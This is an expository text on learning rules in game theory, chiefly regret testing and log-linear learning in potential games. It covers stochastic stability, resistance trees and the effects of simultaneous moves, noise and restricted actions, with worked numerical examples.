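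The players' payoff tables also grow exponentially with n, but their size doesn't explain the bounds. In games with equally large tables, the number of bits needed to find a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of players and the number of digits in the payoffs.

### Regret testing

*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) presents a learning rule for two-player games that players can follow without knowing they have an opponent. Each player has a set of probability distributions over actions. In each round of a long period, the player usually draws an action from their current distribution, but occasionally picks one uniformly at random instead.

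At the end of each day, the player compares the average payoff from the hat with the average payoff from each action during calls. If some action did better than the hat by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new hat at random, and every hat has a positive chance of being picked. Otherwise the player keeps the hat for another day.

If player 1's hat in the A/B game contains only A tickets and player 2's only B tickets, player 1 averages about 30 from the hat but about 50 from playing B during calls, and so picks a new hat. If both hats contain only A tickets, each player averages about 40 from the hat and about 10 from playing B, and keeps the hat. The players also keep their hats if each hat contains four A tickets and six B tickets, because both actions then have an expected payoff of 34. Regret testing can therefore keep the players at the mixed equilibrium for a long time, which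 is a drawback if the goal is a pure equilibrium.

Foster and Young prove that, for any finite two-player game, the parameters of their learning rule can be set so that the players' strategies are at an approximate equilibrium with probability close to one in every sufficiently late round. The players sometimes leave an approximate equilibrium after an unlucky run of payoffs, but they take much less time to find another than they spend at one.

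In *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, Germano and Lugosi extend the method to any number of players. The players occasionally change strategy for no reason, gradually lengthen their days and shrink their tolerances, and search mostly near their last strategy. In almost all games, their mixed strategies then converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one, even if they see only their own payoffs. This is consistent with Babichenko's theorem because the players never stop experimenting, although they experiment in a shrinking share of rounds.

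These results show that suitable rules exist, but few designers would want to use them. The players must all start and end each day at the same time and, in Germano and Lugosi's version, use the same settings and keep ever longer records. The time needed grows at least exponentially with the number of players and actions. With ten players, two actions each and ten tickets per hat, there are 26 billion combinations of hats to search.

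The table compares the guarantees, with "settles" meaning permanently, at a pure equilibrium and with probability one.

| What each player uses | Games | Strongest guarantee | What rules out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff function and current mixed strategies, no randomness | Special classes, such as two-player potential games | Strategies converge to the set of equilibria | Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem for general games |
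| Own payoff function and the last profile | Two-player games without ties that have a pure equilibrium | Play settles | Hart and Mas-Colell's examples with ties or a third player |
| Own payoff function and the last two profiles | All games with a pure equilibrium | Play settles | Hart and Mansour's bounds on speed |
| Own actions and payoffs only | Interdependent games with a pure equilibrium | Pure equilibrium in any chosen share of rounds below 100% | Babichenko's theorem that play cannot be guaranteed to settle |
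| Own actions and payoffs only | Almost all games | Mixed strategies converge to an equilibrium, which may be mixed | The same theorem, for play settling at a pure equilibrium |

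## Log-linear learning and why it favours the highest potential

Log-linear learning favours the potential maximiser, whereas the two-round rule and regret testing lead players to an equilibrium without favouring any particular one. In an exact potential game, players using log-linear learning with a large enough β spend nearly all rounds at the maximiser in the long run, wherever they start. Maddux and colleagues point out that several other rules, including best-reply dynamics and fictitious play, also converge to equilibrium in potential games, but that only log-linear learning has been proved to reach the one with the highest potential.

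### The rule

Each round has three steps.

1. A random draw picks one player, with equal chances for all.
2. All the other players repeat their last actions.
3. The drawn player works out what each of their own actions would earn against the others' current actions, and chooses action aᵢ with probability

pᵢ(aᵢ) = exp(β·uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(β·uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum covers all of the player's actions a′ᵢ. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the player chooses the best reply more and more often. The rule gets its name from the fact that the logarithm of each probability is a linear function of the payoff.

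In the A/B game at β = 0.1, a player facing A would earn 40 from A and 10 from B, so the weights are e⁴ = 54.6 and e¹ = 2.7, and the player chooses A with probability 95.3%. A player facing B would earn 30 from A and 50 from B, and chooses B with probability 88.1%. The mistake that loses 30 therefore happens 4.7% of the time, and the one that loses 20 happens 11.9% of the time. Adding 100 to every payoff would not change these probabilities, but multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β means little without the units of payoff.

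In *Population Games*, Blume (1995) gives each player a separate timer that goes off after random, exponentially distributed intervals. Two timers have no chance of going off at the same instant, so the players move one at a time without coordinating, and nobody has to organise the draw.

The economist Lawrence Blume introduced the rule in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), although he traces its model of random choice to a 1927 work by the psychologist Thurstone. Physicists had long used the same process to model magnets, where each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and heat adds randomness. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) shows that in potential games the rule is the same Markov chain as the physicists' "Glauber dynamics". The rule is also called "spatial adaptive play" by Marden and "logit response" by Alós-Ferrer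 and Netzer in *The logit-response dynamics* (2010). Some papers replace β with a temperature T = 1/β.

### The stationary distribution

In an exact potential game, the long-run share of rounds that the players spend at profile a is

μ(a) = exp(β·φ(a)) / C,

where C is the sum of exp(β·φ) over all profiles. The proof uses a condition called detailed balance, which requires the players to move from a to b as often as they move from b to a:

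μ(a)·P(a→b) = μ(b)·P(b→a).

If this holds for every pair of profiles, the flow into each profile equals the flow out of it, so the shares do not change from one round to the next.

Only one player moves at a time, so if a and b differ in the actions of two or more players, both sides are zero. Suppose, then, that they differ only in player i's action. With N players, the chance of drawing player i is 1/N. Let Z be the sum in the denominator of player i's choice rule. It depends only on the others' actions, so it is the same at a and at b. Then

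μ(a)·P(a→b) = [exp(β·φ(a)) / C] · [exp(β·uᵢ(b)) / (N·Z)]

= exp(β·[φ(a) + uᵢ(b)]) / (C·N·Z)

= exp(β·[φ(b) + uᵢ(a)]) / (C·N·Z)

= μ(b)·P(b→a).

The third line holds because uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a) = φ(b) − φ(a) by the definition of the potential, so we can swap a and b in the exponent without changing its value. The stationary distribution is unique because every action always has positive probability.

Statisticians call this process a Gibbs sampler, which draws from a complicated joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. As *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) explains, the variables here are the players' actions. Each player's payoff is the potential plus a term that the player's own action doesn't affect. That term multiplies all of the player's weights by the same factor, so it cancels out of the choice probabilities.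 A player who knows only their own payoffs therefore chooses with exactly the probabilities that the potential would give.

For the A/B game at β = 0.1, the weights are e³ = 20.1 for AA, e² = 7.4 for BB, and 1 for each mismatch. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the shares in the table.

| | AA | BB | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoffs | 40, 40 | 50, 50 | 30, 10 | 10, 30 |
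| Share at β = 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share at β = 0.1 | 68.1% | 25.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Share at β = 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |

The players end up at AA in nearly every round, although both would earn more at BB. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers each player's average payoff from 41.1 to 40.1, because they spend more rounds at AA and fewer at BB, which pays more.

AA's advantage over BB comes from being harder to leave, and a result in Blume's 1995 paper helps to explain this. For any two states, the first's share divided by the second's equals the chance of getting from the second to the first before returning to the second, divided by the chance of the reverse. At β = 0.1, players at BB have a 6.2% chance of reaching AA before returning to BB, where a round in which nobody switches counts as a return. Players at AA have only a 2.3% chance of reaching BB in the same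 way. The ratio of these chances is 2.7, which matches the ratio of AA's 68.1% share to BB's 25.1%.

Game theorists call AA the risk-dominant equilibrium. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to play A or B expects 35 from A and 30 from B, so A is the safer choice. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) describes the same outcome for coordination games on networks, where each player uses one action with all their neighbours. Potentials add up over the links of a network, which makes the preference stronger. With ten links that each carry the A/B game, the potential is 300 if everyone plays A and 200 if everyone plays B. At β = 0.1, the players are then all playing A about 22,000 times as often as they are all playing B.

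### Resistances and trees

Marden and Shamma note that the traditional proof computes the stationary distribution explicitly and so needs a highly structured setting. Many changes to the rule leave that distribution without a simple formula. Young's general theorem on Markov processes with small random disturbances, proved in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), identifies the stochastically stable states without such a formula.

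The method compares how quickly different transitions become rare as the noise goes to zero. For log-linear learning, let ε = exp(−β), so that ε shrinks as β grows. A transition has resistance R if its probability shrinks in proportion to ε^R. Jaleel and Shamma (2018), in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, write the choice rule in a form that makes R visible:

pᵢ(aᵢ) = exp(−β·loss(aᵢ)) / Σ exp(−β·loss(a′ᵢ)).

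The loss is how much less an action earns than the best reply to the others' current actions. As β grows, the denominator approaches the number of best replies, so the numerator alone determines how fast the probability shrinks. The resistance of a switch is therefore its loss, which is zero for a switch to a best reply.

| Switch in the A/B game | Chance if that player is drawn, β = 0.1 | Chance if that player is drawn, β = 0.5 | Resistance |
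|---|---|---|---|
| From AA to a mismatch | 4.7% | 0.00003% | 30 |
| From BB to a mismatch | 11.9% | 0.005% | 20 |
| From a mismatch to AA | 95.3% | nearly 100% | 0 |
| From a mismatch to BB | 88.1% | nearly 100% | 0 |

Marden's thesis sets out the method, which has four steps.

1. Remove the noise and find the smallest sets of states that the players can never leave. In the A/B game these are AA and BB, each on its own.
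2. For every ordered pair of these sets, find the path from one to the other with the lowest total resistance.
3. For each set, find the cheapest tree with that set as its root. A tree has one arrow out of every other set, and following the arrows from anywhere leads to the root. Its cost is the sum of the resistances of its arrows.
4. Compare the roots. The stochastically stable states are those in the sets with the lowest cost.

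With two equilibria, each tree is a single arrow. To get from BB to AA, one player switches to A and loses 20, and the other then follows with no loss, so the tree rooted at AA has a total loss of 20. From AA to BB, the first switch loses 30, so the tree rooted at BB has a total loss of 30. AA has the smaller total, so it is the only stochastically stable profile. The difference of 10 also sets the rate at which BB disappears. Its share relative to AA shrinks like ε¹⁰, or exp(−10β), which agrees with the exact formula.

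Each root has three possible trees when there are three equilibria and 100 million when there are ten, although standard algorithms can find the one with the lowest total resistance without listing them all. Resistances can also be harder to work out for more complicated learning rules. *Rules for Computing Resistance of Transitions of Learning Algorithms in Games*, by Ali, Coucheney and Coupechoux, gives rules for calculating them.

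Young's theorem applies if the noisy process has a single stationary distribution that it approaches from any start, if its transition probabilities approach those of the noise-free process, and if every transition has a well-defined resistance. The Markov chain tree theorem, an exact result that Candogan and colleagues apply to log-linear learning, explains why trees matter. Each tree connects all the states, and its weight is the product of its transition probabilities. A state's stationary probability is proportional to the total weight of the trees rooted at it. As ε shrinks, a tree with total resistance R has a weight of about ε^R, so the trees with the least resistance come to outweigh the rest.

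In the A/B game, the lowest total resistance of a tree is 20 when it is rooted at AA, 30 at BB and 50 at either mismatch. Adding the potential of the root gives 50 for all four profiles. In any exact potential game, this sum is the same for every profile, so the profile with the highest potential has the tree with the lowest resistance. This gives a second proof that log-linear learning favours the potential maximiser.

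Suppose player i's switch leads from a to b. Its resistance is the best-reply payoff minus uᵢ(b), and the resistance of the reverse switch is the same best-reply payoff minus uᵢ(a). The first exceeds the second by uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b), which equals φ(a) − φ(b). These differences add up along a path of several switches, so the same holds for any path from a to b. Reversing the arrows on the path from a to b in any tree rooted at b therefore gives a tree rooted at a whose total resistance is lower by φ(a) − φ(b). If a has the higher potential, no tree rooted at b can have the least total resistance.

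Trees also explain why AA and BB had equal shares under the rule with a fixed 10% chance of a mistake. If every mistake has probability ε, each has a resistance of 1. One mistake is enough to get from either equilibrium to the other, so both trees have a total resistance of 1 and neither equilibrium is favoured.

In larger groups, the number of mistakes can break the tie. Suppose ten people each play the A/B game with the other nine, using one action against everyone. A is the better reply if at least four of the other nine play A. Four mistakes can therefore move the group from all B to all A, but the reverse takes six, so a fixed mistake rate also favours A.

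### What the noise adds to best replies

As β grows without limit, log-linear learning turns into best-reply dynamics, in which the drawn player always chooses a best reply. The players stop at the first strict equilibrium they reach, and who moves first can affect which one that is.

The order of moves can decide the outcome for a whole population. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studies best replies on a grid where each player plays a coordination game with four neighbours. In one case, a player prefers A if even one neighbour plays A. If two adjacent players start with A and everyone else starts with B, the two never switch, and A spreads from them to the whole grid. If only one player starts with A, there is a 4/5 probability that one of the four neighbours moves before that player and adopts A, which then spreads. Otherwise the lone player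 switches to B first, and A disappears for good.

With the payoffs of the A/B game, players on the grid can also get stuck in a mix of A and B. A player with two neighbours on each action earns 140 from A and 120 from B, but with only one neighbour on A, B is better. Suppose four players in a square play A and everyone around them plays B. Each of the four has two neighbours on A, and nobody outside the square has more than one, so players who only give best replies never switch, even though the potential is 120 lower than if everyone played B.

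Robots that have to gather in one place face the same difficulty. Marden models this task as a game in which each robot's payoff is minus the sum of its distances to its neighbours in a communication network. The potential is minus the total length of the links, so in a connected network it is highest when all the robots are in the same place. Suppose six robots can stand at the whole numbers from 0 to 10 on a line, and three are at 0 and three at 10. The robots in each group are all linked to one another, and a single link joins the two groups.

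This is an equilibrium, because a linking robot that took a step towards the other group would be 1 closer to one neighbour but 1 further from two others, a net loss of 1. The groups would stay apart forever under best-reply dynamics, but under log-linear learning the linking robot sometimes takes the step anyway. One of its companions can then follow without a loss, and the third gains by following, so the whole group ends up 1 closer to the other. After enough such steps the groups meet. Once all six are together, any robot that leaves loses at least 2, so they separate less readily than they came together.

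The drawback is that players never entirely stop making mistakes. A larger β makes mistakes at the potential maximiser rarer, but it also keeps players stuck at other equilibria for longer.

### What the proof assumes

The detailed-balance proof requires players to move one at a time. If both players in the A/B game chose anew in every round at β = 0.1, they would play different actions in 41% of rounds instead of 7%. Each would still choose A as often overall as when they move one at a time. This is consistent with a result for two-player potential games proved in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012).

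Every action must also be available in every round. Otherwise the sum Z can differ between a switch and its reverse, and it no longer cancels. For example, a robot that can only move to nearby positions has fewer options in a corner than in the middle of a room. The payoffs a player compares must be exact and refer to the others' current actions. β multiplies any payoff error in the exponent. Marden and Shamma show that modified rules can work without several of these conditions.

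The game must have an exact potential, and all players must use the same β. Maddux and colleagues' example of a game with two equilibria can show why:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 5, 2 | −1, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −5, −4 | 1, 4 |

The potential is 4 at AA and 2 at BB. The easiest way to leave AA is for player 2 to switch, which loses 4. The easiest way to leave BB is for player 1 to switch, which loses 2. With equal β, the players therefore favour AA. If player 1's β is three times player 2's, player 1's switch away from BB has a resistance of 6 instead of 2, measured in units of player 2's β. The resistance to leaving AA is still 4, so the players now favour BB.

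Tripling player 1's payoffs would have the same effect, although the game would still have a weighted potential that is highest at AA. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer find more generally that the rule can fail to select potential maximisers in games that are not exact potential games. A designer should therefore check that all players measure their payoffs in the same units before using log-linear learning.

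The players need not have equal chances of being drawn, as long as every chance is above zero. If player i's chance is qᵢ instead of 1/N, qᵢ cancels from both sides of the detailed-balance equation. Without an exact potential, unequal chances can change the stationary distribution, as *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) shows with an example of five players on a ring. A large β also does not guarantee equilibrium in such games. In the paper's road intersection example, the total share of the three pure equilibria levels off near 65% and is still about that at β = 8.

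## Log-linear learning with payoffs only, simultaneous moves and noise

Few real systems meet all the assumptions of log-linear learning. Robots, for example, decide at the same time, can move only a short distance in each round and measure their payoffs with some error. Modified rules can handle most of these problems, but they usually slow learning, and some departures from the assumptions make the players favour the wrong equilibrium.

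### Simultaneous moves

If the players in the A/B game always move together and choose best replies, they can swap actions forever. From AB, player 1 switches to B and player 2 to A, and in the next round both switch back. The cycle ends as soon as one of them moves alone. *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games* (Bosshard, 2016) shows that best replies reach an equilibrium in every potential game without ties if and only if the players can be ordered so that each sometimes moves alone or only with players earlier in the order.

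Alós-Ferrer and Netzer analyse log-linear learning under any "revision process", which gives each group of players a probability of moving together. The resistance of a joint move is the sum of the movers' losses, each calculated with all other players' actions held fixed. A joint move can therefore skip a bad profile that would stop players who move one at a time.

For example, let three players each choose 0 or 1, and let them all receive the same payoff:

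| Number of players choosing 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each player | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

All-0 and all-1 are both equilibria, and all-0 has the higher potential. When players move one at a time, getting from all-0 to all-1 takes two switches that lower the mover's payoff, one by 2 and one by 8, for a total loss of 10. Leaving all-1 takes only one such switch, which loses 9, so the players favour all-0. But if two players can move together from all-0, each expects to lose only 2, because each compares the current payoff of 10 with the 8 from switching alone. Their joint move has a resistance of 4, and the third player then gains by following. Since 4 is less than 9, all-1 is now the only stochastically stable profile.

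At β = 2, players who move one at a time spend 84% of rounds at all-0 and 11% at all-1. If each player instead revises with probability 0.5 in every round, they spend over 99.9% of rounds at all-1.

Bosshard reports that with two players and no ties, the potential maximiser remains the only stochastically stable profile even if both players occasionally move at once. This can fail when there are ties. Suppose two players each get 1 unless both play B, in which case each gets 0. At AA, neither loses anything by switching alone, so both may switch in the same round and land at BB, which is not an equilibrium. They keep returning to BB however large β is.

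Without ties, simultaneous moves usually affect which equilibrium the players favour rather than whether they reach one. Marden and Shamma prove that only equilibria are stochastically stable if each player sometimes moves alone, best replies can lead from every profile to an equilibrium, and all pure equilibria are strict. The result covers many games without a potential, but not the three-by-three game with actions M, D, U and L, C, R, where best replies can cycle forever.

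To make learning select the potential maximiser again, Marden and Shamma have each player decide independently in each round whether to revise, with a small probability ω. Most revisions then happen alone, because any other given player revises in the same round with probability only ω. In the three-player example, a joint move away from all-0 has a resistance of 4 and a lone move away from all-1 has a resistance of 9. The joint move becomes the rarer one only if ω shrinks faster than exp(−5β) as β grows. At β = 2, all-0 gets a larger share than all-1 only if each player revises less than about once in 12,000 rounds. A designer can avoid such infrequent revision by giving the players random timers, provided they decide almost instantly.

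### Restricted moves

Limits on movement can also change which equilibrium log-linear learning favours. Suppose a robot stands at L, M or R and moves at most one step at a time, while its partner chooses freely between T and B. Both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Robot at L | Robot at M | Robot at R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner plays T** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Partner plays B** | 5 | 4 | 9 |

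The potential maximiser is (L, T), and the other equilibrium is (R, B). To get from (R, B) to (L, T), the robot first steps to M and loses 5. Stepping from M to L then raises its payoff from 4 to 5, but this counts as a loss of 4 because the robot could have returned to R for 9. The total resistance is 9. In the other direction, the partner loses 5 by switching to B, and the robot's step from L to M counts as a loss of only 1 because it can't reach R from L. The total resistance is 6, so the players favour (R, B).

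Binary log-linear learning solves this by comparing two actions at a time. The drawn player picks one reachable alternative a′ at random and switches to it from the current action a with probability

exp(β·uᵢ(a′)) / [exp(β·uᵢ(a)) + exp(β·uᵢ(a′))],

where both payoffs are against the others' current actions. The step from M to L now counts as a gain, so getting from (R, B) to (L, T) has a resistance of 5, against 6 for the return, and the players favour (L, T) again.

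*From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig and Pavel, 2018) gives the two conditions that Marden and Shamma's theorem places on the reachable actions. A player must be able to get from any action to any other in one or more steps, and to reverse every step. A vehicle on a one-way loop meets the first condition but not the second. If both hold, the stochastically stable profiles are exactly the potential maximisers. Hasanbeig and Pavel also combine the binary rule with simultaneous moves in one algorithm.

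At a fixed β, a player who picks uniformly among neighbouring positions spends somewhat more time at positions with more neighbours. In the example, profiles with the robot at M get twice the weight that their potential alone would give them. This factor stays the same as β grows, so it does not change which profile is stochastically stable.

The binary rule is also useful when every action is available, because a player needs only two payoffs per decision instead of the payoff of every action. Maddux and colleagues prove a bound on its convergence time that is only eight times their bound for the full rule. Jaleel and Shamma study Metropolis learning, a similar rule in which the player always accepts an alternative whose payoff is at least as high and accepts a worse one with probability exp(−β·loss). It has the same stationary distribution as log-linear learning when all actions are available.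 They find that the extra information used in log-linear learning does not guarantee that players reach the potential maximiser sooner.

### Payoffs only

The binary rule still requires a player to know what the alternative would pay before choosing it. Marden and Shamma's payoff-based version has the player try the alternative for one round and compare the payoffs from two successive rounds:

```
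Settings: β, experiment rate ω

In each round, each player does the following.

If the player did not experiment in the last round:
    with probability ω, play an action picked at random
        and record this round as an experiment
    otherwise, repeat the last action

If the player experimented in the last round:
    old, u_old = action and payoff in the round before the experiment
    new, u_new = action and payoff in the experiment
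    play new with probability
        exp(β·u_new) / [exp(β·u_old) + exp(β·u_new)]
    otherwise, play old
    (this round is not an experiment)
```

The table follows three rounds of the A/B game at β = 0.1, starting from BB.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats B | Repeats B | 50, 50 |
| 2 | Tries A | Repeats B | 30, 10 |
| 3 | Compares 50 with 30 and adopts A (11.9% chance) | Repeats B | 30, 10 |

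Player 2's payoff falls from 50 to 10, but player 2 does not respond until their next experiment. If that experiment is A, player 2 compares 10 with 40 and adopts A with probability 95.3%, which brings the players to AA. These probabilities are the same as in ordinary log-linear learning, because only one player changed action between the two payoffs being compared.

The comparison goes wrong if the other player also changes action. Suppose both players try B in the same round at AA. Each compares 40 with 50, and at β = 0.5 they both adopt B about 99% of the time, although a player who switched alone would have lost 30. Experiments in successive rounds can mislead too. If player 1 tries A at BB, player 2 receives 10. If player 1 then returns to B while player 2 tries A, player 2 receives 30 and concludes that A is better, although A pays 20 less than B when player 1 plays B.

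Experiments must therefore be rare, and rarer still when β is larger. At AA, both players try B in the same round with probability ω²/4. At BB, a lone player tries and adopts A with probability of about ω·exp(−20β). The players favour AA only if the first event is much rarer than the second, so ω must be well below exp(−20β). This limit is 13.5% at β = 0.1, so experimenting in 1% of rounds is safe. At β = 0.5 it is one round in 22,000. If the players still experiment in 1% of rounds, AA loses its advantage, because they both try B at AA about once in 40,000 rounds, while a lone player leaves BB by mistake only once in 2.2 million rounds.

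Keeping within the limit makes learning very slow. At β = 0.5 and one experiment per 22,000 rounds, a lone player leaves BB about once in 480 million rounds. The players also need a shared clock so that their rounds begin and end together. Pradelski and Young (2011) propose another payoff-only variant, which favours the equilibrium with the highest total payoff instead of the highest potential, so it would select BB in this game.

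### Errors in payoffs

Random errors in the payoffs do not cancel out. A player at AA who overestimates B's payoff by 20 makes a mistake far more often. An equal underestimate in another round cannot offset this, because mistakes were already very rare.

Suppose each payoff a player compares contains a fresh error of +10 or −10 with equal chance. At β = 0.5, the players in the A/B game still spend 98.5% of rounds at AA, compared with 99.3% without errors. Errors of ±20 nearly erase the preference for AA: the players spend about 38% of rounds at AA, 37% at BB and 25% at the two mismatches. Averaging 16 readings before each choice would reduce the typical error from 20 to 5.

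Leslie and Marden (2011), in *Equilibrium selection in potential games with noisy rewards*, show that a version of log-linear learning can still select the potential maximiser when payoffs contain random errors. Maddux and colleagues describe these errors as independent, with mean zero and bounded variance. Their own theorem allows any errors of size at most ξ, where ξ ≤ 1/(2β). The expected potential then falls short of the maximum by at most the chosen ε plus a term proportional to β·ξ.

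With two players, four actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the factor in front of β·ξ exceeds 100 million, even without the constants and logarithms in the formula. The theorem shows that sufficiently small errors do little harm, but with a factor this large, a designer cannot use it to decide how accurate a sensor has to be. Simulating the actual game with realistic errors will be more informative.

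Maddux and colleagues prove a similar result for players who occasionally ignore the payoffs and choose at random. Again the guarantee holds only if random choices are rare enough, and in the A/B game even 1% can be too many. At β = 0.5, a player at AA or BB normally makes a mistake in fewer than one choice in 20,000. If 1% of choices are random, half of those are mistakes, and they far outnumber the payoff-dependent mistakes that favoured AA. The players then spend about half their time at AA and half at BB. At β = 0.1, the same 1% makes little difference. Adding random exploration as a precaution can therefore remove the equilibrium selection that was the reason for choosing log-linear learning.

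Rules that accumulate payoffs over many rounds are more robust to noise. Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014) study one such family and find that strict equilibria still attract players who observe their payoffs with noise. The guarantee covers staying near an equilibrium but not reaching the one with the highest potential.

### Unreliable links between players

Players who calculate counterfactual payoffs from their neighbours' actions may receive wrong reports of those actions. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (January 2026) studies coordination games in which a player earns a fixed amount for each neighbour who chooses the same action. Each report is either flipped with probability p or lost with probability q.

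If the players average the payoffs over many reports before choosing, the stationary distribution keeps its usual form, but with κβ in place of β. The factor κ is 1 − 2p if each report is flipped with probability p, and 1 − q if each is lost with probability q. With 20% of reports flipped, κ is 0.6, so the players behave as if β were 40% lower, and a designer can compensate by dividing β by 0.6. If some links are less reliable than others, each link's weight in the potential is multiplied by its own κ.

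When players act on a single report per neighbour, the learning process no longer has this simple stationary distribution. In simulations with 100 players on rings, grids, stars and random networks, using a single report and averaging several performed about equally well at β = 0.5. At β = 2, averaging led to clearly better coordination and less variation between runs. Averaging five to ten reports per neighbour gave most of the benefit. Players can also take a majority vote over the reports. With five reports and p = 0.2, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

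The compensation works because matching on either action gives the same payoff in these games. The A/B game lacks this symmetry. With 20% of reports flipped, the average advantage that a player facing A sees in A falls from 30 to 20, and the average advantage that a player facing B sees in B falls from 20 to 10. Both fall by the same amount, so AA keeps its lead over BB, but dividing β by 0.6 would increase that lead instead of restoring the original distribution. With 40% of reports flipped, a player facing B would see no average advantage in B.

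### Games that change during learning

The players' actions may change the game. If many people wear masks, for example, an epidemic shrinks, which gives people less reason to wear one. The action profile alone then no longer determines the payoffs, so the resistance-tree method does not directly apply.

Collins, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments*, solve this for some games with two actions, 0 and 1. They compare the changing game with a fixed potential game whose potential is maximised only when every player chooses 1. Whatever has happened so far, action 1 must give at least as high a payoff as in the fixed game, and action 0 at most as high a payoff, even when additional players choose 1 in the changing game. If these conditions hold, every player choosing 1 is the only stochastically stable profile in the changing game too.

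The proof runs the two games side by side with linked random draws, so that every player who chooses 1 in the fixed game also chooses 1 in the changing one. The changing game is therefore at least as likely as the fixed one to have every player choosing 1 in every round, not just in the long run. *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2022) extends the method to other rules, including best replies.

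One of their examples has ten firms on a ring that decide whether to share information about cyberattacks. Sharing costs a firm 0.4, and it receives information worth v from each neighbour that also shares. Universal sharing is an equilibrium if v is above 0.2, but it maximises the potential only if v is above 0.4. When v varied randomly between 0.401 and 0.501 in a simulation at β = 10, all the firms soon shared and mostly kept sharing. When v was fixed at 0.401 for comparison, they did not clearly settle. Universal sharing then has a potential only 0.01 higher than no sharing, which makes it just 1.1 times as frequent.

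In the mask example, a player who matches a neighbour gets a payoff of λ plus the infected share of the population if both wear masks, and 1 if neither does. Mask-wearing prevails in the long run if λ plus the lowest infected share that can persist is above 1. The 2022 article calculates this share as 1 minus the ratio of the recovery rate to the infection rate with masks. The 2021 version used the ratio itself, so its numerical condition is unreliable.

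The method needs an action that stays good enough throughout, so it does not help with a search task in which a location becomes worthless once a robot has searched it.

### Players who do not follow the rule

A player's best replies don't depend on β, so in games where best replies lead to strict equilibria, players with different values of β still spend most rounds at an equilibrium if every β is large. They may favour an equilibrium with a lower potential, as in the earlier example where one player's β was three times the other's. This does not happen in the A/B game if both values grow in proportion, because each player loses 30 by leaving AA and only 20 by leaving BB. Players are at an equilibrium less often if one player's β stays at zero. If player 2 always chooses at random and player 1 nearly always gives a best reply, they match in only 75% of rounds, split equally between AA and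 BB.

If one player never revises, the detailed-balance proof still holds for the others. They still play an exact potential game, and they favour the highest potential they can reach given that player's fixed action. If player 2 in the A/B game always plays B, player 1 almost always plays B too, and both earn 50 instead of 40.

A few such players can change the outcome for a larger group, such as the earlier ten people who each use one action against all the others in the A/B game. If one person always plays B, the potential is 1,080 when the other nine play A and 900 when they play B, so the nine favour A. If two people always play B, the potential is 860 when the other eight play A and 900 when they play B. At β = 0.1, the eight are then all playing B about 55 times as often as they are all playing A. *Stochastic adaptive learning with committed players in games with strict Nash equilibria*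 (Funai, 2023) studies such players under a related rule in which players learn from past payoffs.

| Assumption dropped | Modified rule | What is still guaranteed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player moves at a time | Each player revises independently with a small probability ω | Potential maximisers are stochastically stable | ω must shrink exponentially as β grows |
| Every action is available | Binary log-linear learning | Same | Players must be able to reach every action and reverse every step |
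| Players know counterfactual payoffs | Payoff-based log-linear learning | Same | Very rare experiments and a shared clock |
| Payoffs are exact | Log-linear learning, preferably with averaged readings | Near-maximal potential if errors are small enough | Repeated measurements; the proven tolerance is tiny |
| Links are reliable | Averaged reports from each neighbour | In symmetric coordination games, the usual distribution with κβ in place of β | About five to ten reports per neighbour for most of the benefit |
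| The game stays the same | None needed | All-1 is stochastically stable if a suitable fixed game exists | Only two actions, one of which must stay good enough |
| All players use the same β | None known to restore the selection in general | Equilibrium in most rounds if best replies lead to strict equilibria and every β is large | The potential maximiser may lose its advantage |
| Every player revises | None needed | The highest potential given the fixed actions | A few fixed players can change the outcome |

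## Setting the noise and estimating the waiting time in log-linear learning

In log-linear learning, the benefit of raising β soon levels off because the potential maximiser's share of rounds cannot exceed 100%. But the time players need to leave a lesser equilibrium keeps growing exponentially with β.

### The trade-off in the A/B game

Suppose the players start at BB with β = 0.5. Whoever the draw picks would earn 30 from A and 50 from B, and so switches to A with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or once in 22,027 rounds. The next draw decides what happens to this mismatch. If it picks the player who still plays B, that player almost certainly follows to A, and the players are at AA. If it picks the one who has just switched, that player almost certainly goes back to B. The two cases are equally likely, so the players need two such attempts on average, and each takes 22,027 rounds plus one more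 for the second draw:

2 × (22,027 + 1) ≈ 44,000 rounds.

A player who leaves AA loses 30 instead of 20, so e¹⁵ replaces e¹⁰ and the wait in the other direction is about 6.5 million rounds. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β.

| β | Long-run share at AA | Average rounds from BB to AA | Average rounds from AA to BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.1% | 18 | 46 |
| 0.2 | 87.7% | 112 | 817 |
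| 0.3 | 95.2% | 810 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 44,000 | 6.5 million |
| 1 | 99.995% | 970 million | 21 trillion |

At one round per second, players starting at BB need about 12 hours to reach AA with β = 0.5, and 31 years with β = 1. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 increases AA's long-run share by only 0.7 percentage points.

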